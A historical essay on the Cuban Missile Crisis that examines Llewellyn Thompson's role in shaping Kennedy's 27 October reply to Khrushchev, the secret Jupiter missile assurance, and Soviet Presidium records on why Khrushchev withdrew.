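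Historians have more than one version of what the men said next. Bundy transcribed the day's tapes himself in the 1980s, and *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) gives a shortened text with a commentary by James Blight. It substitutes a one-line summary for some of Kennedy's bluntest predictions that Khrushchev would not go back to his first offer. Stern, who worked from the recordings after their release, quotes them at length in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*. A critique on the same site compares some of his quotations, from 29 October, with transcripts by the University of Virginia's Miller Center, and lists misidentified speakers and missed words. The transcript of an earlier meeting, the CIA's *Off-the-Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962), carries a printed warning to check every quotation against the audio.

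The accounts differ only slightly on the exchange that made Thompson famous. Blight and Thompson's daughters attribute the opening lines to the same speakers, and Stern's paraphrase of what Thompson said fits their accounts.

### The morning meeting

Bundy at first wanted to hold Khrushchev to the private offer. He found it very odd that Khrushchev would change his terms overnight after sending Kennedy a personal letter. Kennedy told him to suppose that Khrushchev had changed them. Bundy said he would then write back that he preferred "your interesting proposals of last night". Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, similarly wanted to settle Cuba now and talk about anything else later.

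Kennedy thought this missed the difficulty. He had to treat a public offer as the Soviet position, and he expected most people to find it fair. He asked what the Turkish government had said about giving up the Jupiters. He had been raising the question for a week, but Rusk admitted that nobody had talked to the Turks. The State Department had only asked American ambassadors for their opinions. Ball said that an approach to Turkey would be "extremely unsettling". Kennedy replied that the situation was already unsettling.

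Kennedy wanted neither to accept nor to refuse the trade. The United States would insist that work on the missile sites stop, and would discuss Turkey only after it had stopped. That afternoon Kennedy sent a message along these lines to U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations. The message, as recorded in the Office of the Historian's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962), begins by mentioning the "number of proposals" made in the previous 36 hours and asks U Thant to find out urgently whether the Soviet side would halt work on the sites.

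Thompson spoke several times that morning, mostly against bargaining over Turkey. He wanted Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, to declare at once that the United States would not discuss its Turkish bases. He also noticed that Khrushchev had written of "the means which you consider aggressive" rather than only of missiles. The phrase could include aircraft and technicians, so an equal exchange might require the United States to give up its whole base in Turkey.

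Thompson was less sure why Khrushchev had changed his terms. Bruno Kreisky, the Austrian foreign minister, had suggested a missile trade in a speech two days earlier, and Thompson thought Khrushchev might have taken it for an American hint. He raised this possibility again that evening, citing both Kreisky and the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann, who had proposed the same trade in the *Washington Post*. Asked earlier that day about Khrushchev's two letters, Thompson said Khrushchev had written the first one himself and sent it without clearing it with anyone.

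### "I don't agree, Mr. President"

At the four o'clock meeting, other men supplied more of the eventual reply. Robert Kennedy wanted to see whether a promise not to invade Cuba would be enough. Edwin Martin, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, suggested answering Khrushchev's letter of the 26th with a letter that said "thank you, yes" and left out Turkey. Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel and speechwriter, proposed answering the private letter privately and waiting a day or two to answer the public one.

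The president objected that this would lose time. He predicted that Khrushchev would say he was glad to settle Cuba and then ask what the Americans thought about Turkey. By then it would be Monday afternoon, and more missiles would be ready to fire. Ball had news that supported the president. According to Stern, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations had told U Thant that the Friday letter was meant to reduce tension and that the Saturday one "contained the substantive proposal".

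Thompson first objected to the terms of a trade. He told Kennedy that even with the missiles gone, Soviet planes and technicians would remain in Cuba, which would be unacceptable and leave the president worse off. Kennedy answered that American planes and technicians would still be in Turkey. He said that in a day or two he might have to order 500 sorties and possibly an invasion, "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey". He added that "everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow", and that the allies who now wanted him to refuse the trade would feel differently then.

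This was Kennedy's strongest argument of the day, and Thompson had no direct answer to it. But Kennedy didn't want to accept the trade immediately either. Bundy told him that if he was sure the trade was the best way out, he should send Khrushchev a personal telegram at once. Kennedy said no, he would rather tighten the blockade than force a deal on Turkey and NATO, and he hoped to persuade them to want it.

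The group returned to the draft reply. Kennedy said they probably would not get the weapons out of Cuba by negotiation without taking American weapons out of Turkey. He told Thompson he had no doubt that Khrushchev would hold to a demand he had made in public. Thompson replied, "I don't agree, Mr. President, I think there's still a chance" of getting Khrushchev back to the other offer. Kennedy asked, "He'll back down?"

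Thompson started with a fact everyone in the room knew, that Khrushchev had already made the other proposal. Anyone could see that from Khrushchev's letter without special knowledge of him, although the letter was vague enough to leave room for doubt. McNamara reread it and said that evening that it was twelve pages of "fluff" with no offer to remove the missiles.

Thompson added that the public demand was "maybe, just pressure on us" to accept the first terms. The order of speakers in Bundy and Blight indicates that the line is his, and it matches his later remark that the Russians had suddenly thought they could demand more. Rusk had wondered about the same thing during the meeting, according to the JFK Library summary. Thompson's view was a guess about Soviet tactics. He offered no evidence from his years in Moscow, and the message from the Soviet ambassador to U Thant suggested otherwise.

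Thompson then spoke as a specialist about what he thought Khrushchev needed, which was to be able to say "I saved Cuba, I stopped an invasion". An American pledge not to invade would let him say that and leave Turkey for a later discussion. Kennedy still did not see how Khrushchev could withdraw the missiles after tying them publicly to Turkey. Thompson pointed out that even in the public letter, which the others had in front of them and could check, Khrushchev blamed the whole crisis on the American threat to Cuba. If Kennedy removed that threat, Khrushchev could use his own account of the crisis to justify withdrawing the missiles.

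Thompson had said only that there was "still a chance", and he could have said that while thinking the attempt would probably fail. Thompson and Thompson write that their father still believed the Soviets would remove the missiles without the trade, which is much firmer than anything he said in this exchange.

Kennedy said everything depended on whether they could get a deal on Cuba alone or would have to accept the link with Turkey. "Tommy doesn't think we do," he said of Thompson, but he himself still thought they would have to. Robert Kennedy argued that Khrushchev must have been shaken or he would not have written on Friday at all. The president replied, "That's last night," but agreed to send the letter. A little later he said, "Tommy isn't so sure, but anyway, we can try this thing," and added that he was certain Khrushchev would raise Turkey again.

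Kennedy made this choice before he knew that a Soviet missile had brought down the U-2. Blight points out that Robert Kennedy's memoir gives the impression that the president settled on the reply in the shock of the news. But the president had sent his brother to discuss the reply with Stevenson well before the news came, and Robert Kennedy was back in the room when it did.

### The Cuba-only reply

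The advisers had two drafts, one by Stevenson and one by the State Department. Robert Kennedy disliked Stevenson's because it sounded defensive, as if the Russians had thrown the Americans off balance. He preferred the State Department's, which he summarized as "You made an offer to us, and we accept it". The president saw little difference between them. Robert Kennedy asked why they were bothering the president with it, and the president told him he might as well work it out with Stevenson. Sorensen offered to combine the drafts.

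The resulting *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (Kennedy, 1962) left Washington at 8:05 p.m. Kennedy welcomed Khrushchev's letter of the 26th but first demanded that work on the bases cease and that the Soviet side render the weapons inoperable under United Nations arrangements. If Khrushchev did this promptly, their representatives in New York could work out a permanent settlement that weekend. The Soviet Union would remove the weapons under supervision and send no more. Once the United Nations had arrangements in place to ensure this, the United States would lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion. Kennedy thought they could announce the terms "within a couple of days".

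Kennedy repeated the demand that work on the Cuban missile sites stop in the last paragraph of his letter. It protected him if Thompson was wrong. If Khrushchev stopped work but still insisted on the removal of the missiles in Turkey, Kennedy would have lost a day or two but no military ground. If the work continued, he would have a clear public complaint.

Kennedy mentioned the second letter in his reply, although in the popular story he ignored it. He said that a settlement over Cuba would allow the two governments to work towards an agreement on "other armaments", as Khrushchev had proposed in that letter. He was also ready to consider, with his allies, useful ideas for easing tension between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Kennedy himself had added the offer to discuss the public proposals to the draft. When Rusk suggested language that put Turkey off until after the Cuban crisis, Kennedy asked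 whether this rejected Khrushchev's proposal. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said it rejected only the immediate connection with Turkey. "We're not rejecting the tie-in," Kennedy said.

The letter to Khrushchev did not mention Turkey by name but left the subject open. It also warned that linking Cuba to wider questions of European security would bring "a grave risk to the peace of the world". Kennedy released the text of the private letter to the press. Thompson had asked for something like this that afternoon. He said that Khrushchev had broadcast his second offer before Kennedy received it, and that Kennedy should likewise make the correspondence public to turn the world's attention back to Cuba.

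### A harder line in the evening

Kennedy left the room in the early evening, and while he was away opinion moved towards the trade he wanted. McNamara said that an attack on Cuba would probably lead to a Soviet attack on the Jupiters, which NATO would have to answer. He proposed disarming the Jupiters first, so that the Soviet Union would have less reason to strike them. Lyndon Johnson, the vice-president, asked why they shouldn't trade the missiles if McNamara was willing to give them up. Ball said he would accept Khrushchev's offer, and that NATO wasn't much use if this could wreck it. John McCone, the director of the CIA, wanted to threaten Khrushchev over the U-2 and in the same message "trade these Turkish things out right now".

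Thompson still opposed a trade. "I can't believe it's necessary," he said, because the night before Khrushchev had been willing to settle for less. Johnson asked him what had happened since. Thompson said that either Khrushchev's colleagues had overruled him, or Lippmann's column and Kreisky's speech had misled the Soviet leaders into thinking that Washington was ready to deal. In either case, he thought, any sign of interest in a trade would encourage them to ask for more.

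Thompson also favoured more force. He thought the Soviet leaders would change their minds if the United States took "continued forceful action", such as stopping a ship or destroying an anti-aircraft missile site. Dillon asked whether he would rather send an ultimatum threatening all the sites or attack one. Thompson was inclined to attack one, and Johnson said, "You warhawks ought to get together."

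This advice was dangerous because the officials assumed that Soviet soldiers manned the anti-aircraft sites, and Thompson had himself warned about killing them earlier in the crisis. According to an account at History News Network, Kennedy said Thompson felt strongly that an attack that killed thousands of Russians would provoke Khrushchev more than a halt to his ships would. Attacking one site would have killed fewer people, but it would still have been an American attack on Soviet troops.

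When the president came back, Bundy told him that the group disagreed and asked Thompson to explain. Thompson said they had to choose between preparing to attack and trying to bring Khrushchev back to a peaceful settlement. If they wanted the settlement, they should give no sign of accepting the Turkish proposal. Khrushchev had "upped the price" and "upped the action", Thompson argued, and the way to bring him back was to do more themselves and leave Turkey out.

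Kennedy agreed that "of course" they should try that route first, since the letter already took it. He immediately added that they should talk to NATO about the missiles in Turkey. He told them he could not very well invade Cuba when he might have removed the missiles there by a deal. With that on the record, he did not see how they would have "a very good war".

### The secret assurance and the plan behind it

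Kennedy then invited eight of the advisers into the Oval Office: McNamara and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, Rusk, Ball, Bundy, Sorensen, Robert Kennedy and Thompson. Robert Kennedy was about to see Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and the president wanted their advice on what his brother should say. In Stern's account, they soon agreed that he should warn Dobrynin that military action was close and offer the no-invasion pledge. The president kept pressing for something on the Jupiters.

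Rusk suggested that Robert Kennedy tell Dobrynin that there could be no public exchange, but that the president was prepared to remove the missiles from Turkey once the crisis was over. The promise would lapse if the Soviet government ever mentioned it. The group quickly accepted the idea. Historians depend on the participants' memories for what they said, and in 1987 Blight could list only those who had "probably" known about the mission.

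In *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), Dobrynin reported that he and Robert Kennedy talked alone. Kennedy began with the U-2 and said that the military was demanding permission to return fire, which the government would have to give. Dobrynin interrupted to ask what right American planes had to fly over Cuba. Moscow therefore received the private promise along with a threat to return fire.

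Thompson had spent the day arguing against the kind of concession Kennedy was now making, but no surviving account has him objecting in the Oval Office. He may have seen the assurance as different from the trade he had opposed, and in one respect it was. His complaint about planes and technicians concerned a strictly equal exchange, while the Cuba-only reply still required the removal of every offensive weapon and Robert Kennedy's promise covered only the Jupiters. But Thompson had also told Kennedy about an hour earlier to give no indication on Turkey, and the assurance gave Khrushchev a very clear one.

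The public did not learn of the Jupiter deal for years. The National Security Archive records that Bundy and Rusk kept insisting that Robert Kennedy had given only an informal assurance. Sorensen, the uncredited editor of Robert Kennedy's memoir, admitted at a Moscow conference in January 1989, after some prodding from Dobrynin, that the Jupiters had been part of a deal.

Kennedy also prepared in case Khrushchev rejected both the letter and the private promise. Rusk arranged for Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, to approach U Thant if Rusk gave the signal. U Thant would then propose, as if the idea were his own, that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey and the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. Kennedy could then accept a United Nations plan instead of a Soviet demand, and Khrushchev would find it hard to refuse terms he had already broadcast.

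Rusk revealed this arrangement in 1987. *Would Have Made ’62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported him as saying that only he, Kennedy and Cordier had known about it, so the evidence for it is very largely his own word. He also said Kennedy had been considering other options, including a tighter blockade, and would not necessarily have used this one immediately. Stern treats the arrangement as proof that Kennedy was determined to trade if he had to, but Rusk's account supports the weaker claim that Kennedy had made sure he could trade.

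When the full ExComm met again at nine that night, most of its members knew nothing about the promise to Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy, back from seeing him, argued that they should keep Turkey out of the next morning's NATO meeting and wait. Thompson warned that if they told the allies they might make a deal, "It'll become public." The president agreed not to approach the Turkish government for 24 hours. He said they might later "have to get back on the Jupiter thing", but he was hiding from most of the group that his brother had just brought up the Jupiters with Dobrynin.

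### Who thought of it

Within weeks the reply became known as the "Trollope ploy", after a woman in an Anthony Trollope novel who treats a squeeze of the hand as a proposal of marriage. Kennedy had similarly treated a vague letter as a firm offer. Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett reported in The Saturday Evening Post (1962) that Robert Kennedy had "dreamed up the 'Trollope ploy'". According to Stern, they drew on leaks from the Kennedy brothers.

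Kennedy had a good reason to like the story that a clever letter had resolved the crisis, because it helped conceal his promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Hours after Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba, Kennedy telephoned the three living former presidents. He told Truman that the Russians had accepted "the earlier proposal", and told Hoover that Khrushchev had gone back to a more reasonable position. Eisenhower, who had negotiated with Khrushchev, asked whether there were any other conditions. Kennedy said there were none except the promise not to invade.

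Later writers gave the credit to different people. Robert Kennedy (1969) claimed it for himself in *Thirteen Days*, saying that "Ted Sorensen and others" had supported him. The historian Arthur Schlesinger had already credited him in 1965. That same year, Sorensen wrote that the president had made the decision and left the wording to him and Robert Kennedy. Rusk thought that Thompson had the idea and that Robert Kennedy first raised it in the meeting. McNamara credited Thompson more than once, including in *The Fog of War*, Errol Morris's film about McNamara.

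Sorensen eventually credited Thompson, too. In the National Security Archive's *Sorensen interview with Jenny and Sherry* (2010), he told Thompson's daughters that their father had said, "I suggest we ignore the second letter and answer the 1st". Sorensen said he and Robert Kennedy had immediately agreed. He said Thompson deserved "a great deal of the credit" for ending the crisis, and that without him perhaps none of them would be there to talk about it. Thompson and Thompson, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, hope his account will settle the matter. They add that relying on the tapes alone is a mistake, because the participants held many important conversations that Kennedy did not record.

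They are right about the missing conversations. The Oval Office meeting is the best example, and the advisers also had several hours to talk between that Saturday's morning and afternoon sessions. But Sorensen's memory is weak support for such an exact claim. He was recalling one remark after 47 years, in a conversation with Thompson's daughters, and he had given a different account in 1965. When they reminded him that Thompson had attended the Oval Office meeting, which Sorensen had described in his own book, he said he had forgotten, and he couldn't recall what Thompson had contributed there.

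The order of events is also evidence against Thompson having proposed the idea first. The advisers first heard of the second letter during the morning meeting, which was being taped, and within minutes Bundy proposed answering the earlier one. Thompson therefore had almost no time to suggest this off the record before Bundy did. He might have pressed the idea on Rusk or Sorensen later in the day, which would explain why both remembered it as his.

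Several advisers contributed to the reply, and most of the quarrel comes from treating it as a single idea. Bundy was the first to say he would rather deal with Friday's terms. Martin described a letter that thanked Khrushchev and left Turkey out, Sorensen wanted to keep it private, and Robert Kennedy insisted on a plain acceptance. Thompson explained why Khrushchev might say yes, which gave the others a reason they had lacked to think the letter they wanted to send might work.

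*Dean Rusk interviewed by Richard Rusk and Thomas Schoenbaum* (Digital Library of Georgia, 1985) records Rusk saying that if the sixteen members of the ExComm each wrote a history of the crisis, there would be "sixteen rather different stories". He attributed the differences to where each man had sat. Several of those who later praised Thompson had also spent years protecting a secret about this question.

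### Did he change Kennedy's mind?

The best-known account is that Thompson persuaded Kennedy. McNamara and Rusk remembered Thompson as the source of the reply, and Blight calls his exchange with Kennedy "pivotal". Stern quotes a later judgement, based on Bundy's transcripts, that Thompson "certainly persuaded the President" that the idea might work. Zelikow is often counted on this side, but he praises Thompson's judgement on Turkey, which does not show that Thompson persuaded Kennedy.

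Blight's commentary is more cautious than the word "pivotal" suggests. He writes that Thompson did not convince Kennedy easily, and that the president seems never to have quite believed in a settlement based on the no-invasion pledge alone. In his account, Thompson's influence was partly indirect, because Robert Kennedy, Bundy and Sorensen pushed harder once Thompson had openly contradicted the president. Blight was also writing before Sorensen's admission in Moscow, when it was easier to believe that the letter had ended the crisis by itself.

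McNamara is a poor witness on this point. In the film he presented himself as the president's main ally in keeping the country out of war. In History News Network's *The Trollope Ploy Myth Lives On*, Stern quotes the journalist Fred Kaplan, who called these recollections "a self-serving travesty", and shows McNamara telling Bundy on the 27th that "the military plan now is basically invasion". Since McNamara misremembered his own advice so badly, he may well have made Thompson's sound neater than it was.

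Stern argues that Kennedy stayed unconvinced and sent the letter largely to placate his advisers. The tapes support the first claim. Kennedy said that Khrushchev "isn't gonna give us" the Friday terms, and he repeated it after Thompson answered him and again when he agreed to the letter. He then offered the Jupiters privately and arranged another way to trade them, which suggests he expected the letter alone to fail.

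The claim about placating is harder to support. Kennedy never gives that motive on the tape, and Stern infers it from Kennedy's lack of enthusiasm. Stern writes that the advisers opposed a trade "all but unanimously", which fits the morning. But by early evening Ball, McCone and Johnson were all prepared to give up the Jupiters, and McNamara had called a trade a realistic solution. If Kennedy had only been humouring his advisers, he could have stopped then, but he stayed with the letter. He also had his own reasons for not publicly accepting the trade that day. He had turned down Bundy's suggestion of an immediate telegram because he wanted Turkey and NATO to agree first, and they had not. In the meantime, a letter about Cuba was something useful he could send.

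The evidence better fits the view that Thompson helped change the order of Kennedy's steps but did not change what Kennedy expected to happen. Before the exchange, Kennedy was asking whether to go immediately to the Turkish government or call a NATO meeting to prepare them for a trade. Afterwards he tried the Cuban offer first, and by the end of the night he had put off the approach to Turkey for a day. He still expected to need the trade, and the promise to Dobrynin meant that he did not have to wait to find out whether he would.

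Even this is hard to credit to Thompson alone. In Stern's account, Kennedy had already said "Let's start with our letter", and that they would have to "finesse" Khrushchev, before Thompson told him there was still a chance. Bundy had urged the same course since morning, and Robert Kennedy persuaded the president that night to keep Turkey out of the NATO meeting. The evidence for Thompson's influence is that Kennedy, who argued with everyone that afternoon, twice named him as the person who saw Khrushchev differently, and cited no one else's opinion of what Khrushchev would do. Since the president and the others had all read the same two letters, Thompson's disagreement was the only information Kennedy could not have supplied himself.

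Kennedy did not follow the rest of Thompson's advice that day. Thompson opposed any sign of flexibility on Turkey, but Kennedy secretly sent one. Kennedy also decided to wait, although Thompson leaned towards attacking an anti-aircraft site. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he planned to hit the sites only if the Cubans or Russians fired on American planes the next day, and only after he knew how U Thant's talks had gone.

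Kennedy had treated Thompson's opinion in much the same way earlier in the crisis. Thompson thought Khrushchev would mind having Russians killed more than having his ships stopped, which supported the blockade Kennedy had already chosen. After explaining this view, Kennedy added, "Now, who knows that?"

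## Whether Thompson read Khrushchev correctly

On Sunday 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles, and he did not mention Turkey. Thompson had predicted that Khrushchev would give up the public demand for a trade, and on this point he seems to have been right and President Kennedy wrong. By Saturday evening Thompson also thought that no trade of any kind was necessary. Nobody tested this, because Robert Kennedy privately promised that same night that the Jupiters would be removed. Thompson also expected Khrushchev to be content if he could say that he had saved Cuba.

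Vladimir Malin, an aide to Khrushchev, took notes at Presidium meetings during the crisis. Thomas Blanton, introducing a translation of the notes in the Cold War International History Project Bulletin, considers them the closest historians are likely to get to a Soviet version of the ExComm tapes. They are much less detailed than the tapes, and Malin often reduced a whole discussion to a phrase or two.

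### The bargain Khrushchev described on 25 October

Khrushchev outlined a settlement to the Presidium on Thursday 25 October, the day before he sent the first letter. According to Malin's notes of the meeting, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), he wanted to tell Kennedy, "You give a commitment not to touch Cuba", and in return the Soviet Union would dismantle the missiles and let UN inspectors check. His colleagues called this a correct and reasonable tactic. In notes by a second official, Aleksei Serov, which the archive publishes separately, Khrushchev denied that this was capitulation and said it would save Cuba "for 2-3 more years". Neither Malin nor Serov recorded any mention of Turkey.

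Two days later Thompson, who knew nothing of this meeting, described almost the same bargain to Kennedy, including Khrushchev's claim to have saved Cuba. The notes are the best evidence that Thompson understood what Khrushchev wanted. But Khrushchev's terms, as Serov reported them, fell short of Kennedy's demand that every offensive weapon be removed. Khrushchev talked of withdrawing the R-12s, the medium-range missiles already in Cuba, and leaving "the other missiles" there. He added that missiles could appear on the island again if need be.

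Thompson's evidence was weaker than the Presidium notes. He had only the vague letter of the 26th, which American officials read together with Fomin's offer to dismantle the bases. Fomin, whose real name was Aleksandr Feklisov, ran the KGB's Washington station. In *Using KGB Documents*, Fursenko and Naftali compared his cables with the account of John Scali, the reporter he had met for lunch, and found strong signs that the Soviet government had not initiated the offer. Feklisov reported that Scali was the one who wondered aloud whether Castro might offer to dismantle the missiles in return for a guarantee. Washington was therefore relying partly on a proposal that Khrushchev had not sent but that happened to match the one he had made to his colleagues.

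### Why Khrushchev asked for Turkey

By Saturday, 27 October, Khrushchev was less afraid. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive notes for that day, he told the Presidium that the Americans probably would not bring themselves to attack, though he could not guarantee it. He thought they had reconsidered an earlier decision to "settle accounts with Cuba". He said the Soviet side should not be obstinate, but that if it also got rid of the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "we will end up victorious". Everyone supported him. He dictated the letter, and the Presidium ordered Moscow radio to broadcast it at five o'clock. The final text left out the demand about Pakistan.

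These notes make it unlikely that hard-liners had overruled Khrushchev, a theory both Bundy and Thompson had raised on Saturday. Thompson had also said that Khrushchev wrote and sent the first letter without clearing it with anyone, but the Presidium had approved its main idea on Thursday. Because Khrushchev's colleagues usually agreed with him in these meetings, their support shows little about their private views, but it does show that he was not carrying out someone else's policy.

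The evidence better supports Thompson's other explanation, that Lippmann's column and Kreisky's speech had misled Moscow. Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the Presidium, told the Cubans that November that the leadership had not thought of trading the Turkish bases until Americans, Lippmann in particular, brought them up. Mikoyan was trying to calm an ally who felt betrayed, so he had a reason to deny that Moscow had planned to bargain with Cuba's defences. But the notes from the 25th, the day of Lippmann's column, fit his account.

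Khrushchev's son Sergei gives a fuller story in American Heritage's *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (2002). He writes that the draft of Friday's letter asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey and Italy. Then an intelligence report arrived that the United States would invade Cuba within two days. It came from a New York newspaper reporter, Warren Rogers, who had been telling friends that he was off to Florida to cover the invasion. Khrushchev struck out the demand. On Saturday morning he read that Rogers had since told a Soviet diplomat over lunch that the invasion was off for now, and he regretted having asked for so little. He broadcast the new terms by radio, hoping they would overtake the first letter, which he knew the Moscow telegraph office had delayed.

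The part about Rogers fits Khrushchev's mood in Saturday's notes. It is harder to believe Sergei Khrushchev's claim that Robert Kennedy had already told Dobrynin on Friday that the president would look favourably on the question of Turkey. If that is true, the second letter was a response to an American offer that Thompson knew nothing about. But in his cable about his talk with Kennedy on Saturday evening, Dobrynin treated Turkey as an open question, and he remembered that Kennedy kept returning to Soviet deception at their previous meeting.

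Khrushchev raised his terms when his fear of an attack eased. This supports Thompson's belief that removing the Jupiters was not among Khrushchev's minimum terms. It does not support his guess that the public demand was only a form of pressure, because Khrushchev wanted the bases gone and thought he might succeed.

### What Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin

Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin at the Justice Department at 7:45 on Saturday evening, 2:45 on Sunday morning in Moscow. The National Security Archive has published both men's accounts. According to Dobrynin's cable, Kennedy warned that returning fire over Cuba would start a chain reaction. He said the government would bomb the missile bases if it had to, the Soviet Union would respond somewhere in Europe, and millions of Americans and Russians would die. He then set out the terms of the president's letter.

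Robert Kennedy talked about the Jupiters only when Dobrynin asked, "And what about Turkey?" Kennedy replied that if that was the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. He said that removing the missiles would take four or five months. The president could say nothing publicly, he explained, because NATO had formally decided to put them in Turkey and a unilateral announcement would tear the alliance apart. Kennedy asked for an answer the next day, but called this "a request, and not an ultimatum". Turkey had come up again within hours, as the president had predicted.

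Robert Kennedy is tougher in his memoir, where he tells Dobrynin that there can be no quid pro quo, that the missiles in Turkey will be gone soon after the crisis anyway, and that if the Soviet Union does not remove its bases in Cuba, "we would remove them". Sorensen, who edited the memoir, had cut a "very explicit" reference in Kennedy's diary to the Jupiters being part of the deal. The historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow still prefer Kennedy's memorandum about the meeting over Dobrynin's cable. Blanton points out that Kennedy wrote the memorandum on 30 October, when the participants were already competing for credit, and that somebody, possibly Kennedy, crossed out its mention of the missile trade in pencil.

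Kennedy's next actions also support the cable. Khrushchev had put the agreement on Turkey into a confidential letter, and on 30 October Kennedy handed it back. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin to the USSR Foreign Ministry*, reported Kennedy's explanation that such a letter might surface one day and ruin his political career. Kennedy nevertheless confirmed the "understanding" twice. He gave his word as a guarantee and added that Rusk and Thompson also knew of it and would tell Dobrynin the same thing. Thompson had argued that the promise was unnecessary.

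### What the order of the notes proves

The Presidium met again on Sunday. Malin's notes, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive protocol for 28 October, begin with two points from Khrushchev: the leadership had ordered retaliation if the Americans attacked, and "We agree to dismantle the missile installations." Khrushchev then dictated his letter to Kennedy. Dobrynin's report comes up only later, in a continuation of the session for which Malin listed a different group of attendees.

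If Khrushchev decided to retreat before he heard of the American promise about the Jupiters, Thompson was right that no trade was needed. *Unsung Mediator*, a study of U Thant's part in the crisis, gives the events in that order. In its account, Khrushchev told the Presidium that "to save the world, we must retreat" before Dobrynin's report arrived, and the report's warning and promise then strengthened his decision.

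But the order of Malin's notes doesn't establish this. Under the item on Dobrynin, he recorded the Presidium's decision to send Castro a letter and an information report. He didn't record when Khrushchev first learned what Dobrynin had written, and an aide could have read it to him hours earlier. A single note-taker could leave out a lot. In the two sets of notes from 25 October, only Malin recorded the offer of UN inspection, and only Serov recorded the idea of withdrawing just the R-12s.

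Sergei Khrushchev reverses the sequence. He describes Oleg Troyanovsky, his father's foreign-affairs aide, reading out Kennedy's letter and then Dobrynin's report before the group discussed what to do. He says his father asked to hear some passages again. Sergei was retelling what Troyanovsky did forty years after the event, and his account includes much dialogue that nobody could have remembered exactly, but it still describes in detail what Malin's notes leave unclear.

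The timing allows either version. If the meeting began at ten, as Sergei Khrushchev writes, Dobrynin's cable had at most about seven hours to reach it. Some cables that weekend were slow. Dobrynin (1962) reports in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA* that Moscow's instructions on how to answer Robert Kennedy reached him an hour and a half after Moscow radio announced the decision. President Kennedy's letter could travel faster because the White House had released it to the press. Khrushchev may well have had the letter's offer, which left out the Jupiters, for some time before he had the promise about them.

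Khrushchev knew about the promise before he announced his decision. Gromyko (1962), in *Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko's Instructions to the USSR Ambassador to the USA*, told Dobrynin to let Robert Kennedy know that his thoughts had met with understanding in Moscow and that a favourable answer would follow by radio that day. Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, the confidential letter that Robert Kennedy returned, wrote that he had left Turkey out of his public message because of the wish Robert Kennedy had conveyed, and that all his proposals "took into account" President Kennedy's agreement to resolve the matter. Khrushchev had a reason to write this, because it tied Kennedy to the promise, but Gromyko had no such reason to misrepresent when Moscow received Dobrynin's report.

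It is also hard to read a decision about Turkey into Malin's second point, because Khrushchev had been willing on Saturday to dismantle the missiles in exchange for the American bases. When Khrushchev agreed on Sunday to dismantle them, Malin did not record whether he had dropped that condition. Khrushchev could have decided early in the meeting to dismantle the missiles, and stopped asking for a public trade only when he heard that Kennedy would deal with Turkey in private.

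### Why Khrushchev gave way

Two days later Khrushchev met Antonín Novotný, the Czechoslovak communist leader. *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records him saying, "Our main aim was to save Cuba." He argued that the Soviet Union had won because it had forced the Americans to promise not to attack, and that the missiles had therefore served their purpose. This is very close to what Thompson had imagined him saying. Khrushchev was making the best of a retreat in front of an ally, but Thompson was predicting the story Khrushchev would want to tell.

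The story did not convince everyone. Castro objected that the Americans could break their promise, and Khrushchev knew that the Chinese leaders would see the withdrawal as surrender. He told Novotný that of course nobody could trust the imperialists, but that they would now find it harder to attack Cuba in front of the whole world.

Khrushchev also told Novotný that he had dropped the condition about Turkey because Kennedy would have had to consult NATO and there was no time. This is very weak evidence for Thompson's view that no trade was needed, because Khrushchev was keeping Robert Kennedy's secret and, in the same conversation, defended lying for the state. He admitted that Gromyko had lied about the missiles in Cuba on the party's orders, "and that was the right thing to do". In his memoirs, Khrushchev wrote that Kennedy had promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey and Italy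 in exchange for the withdrawal from Cuba, but he called the pledge "symbolic" because the missiles were already obsolete.

Fear of an American attack best explains why Khrushchev settled on Sunday. He told Novotný that "we really were on the verge of war", and that he had used the radio because other channels might have been too slow. His order to retaliate shows he took the threat of an attack seriously. His son Sergei adds that during the meeting a report came in that Kennedy would speak on television at five o'clock. Those present assumed Kennedy would announce an invasion, but American television was going to repeat his speech of 22 October.

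A message from Castro made the danger seem worse. He wrote during the night of 26–27 October that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, and advised that if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, the Soviet Union should never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev told Novotný that he was "completely aghast" and described the message as a proposal to start a nuclear war, leaving out the condition that the Americans invade first. In Sergei Khrushchev's account, however, his father had already argued for withdrawal for about an hour when Troyanovsky reported the message. It made him more anxious to hurry, but it probably did not change his mind.

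The evidence conflicts on whether the U-2 shootdown directly influenced Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles. Sergei Khrushchev says his father realized they had to go when he learned that officers in Cuba had shot the plane down without orders from Moscow, since another general might launch a ballistic missile next. But Khrushchev boasted to Novotný about shooting it down, and said the Americans had stopped their flights after he recommended that they stop. Malin's notes from Sunday do not mention the plane. The shootdown certainly affected the decision indirectly, because Robert Kennedy built his warning to Dobrynin around it.

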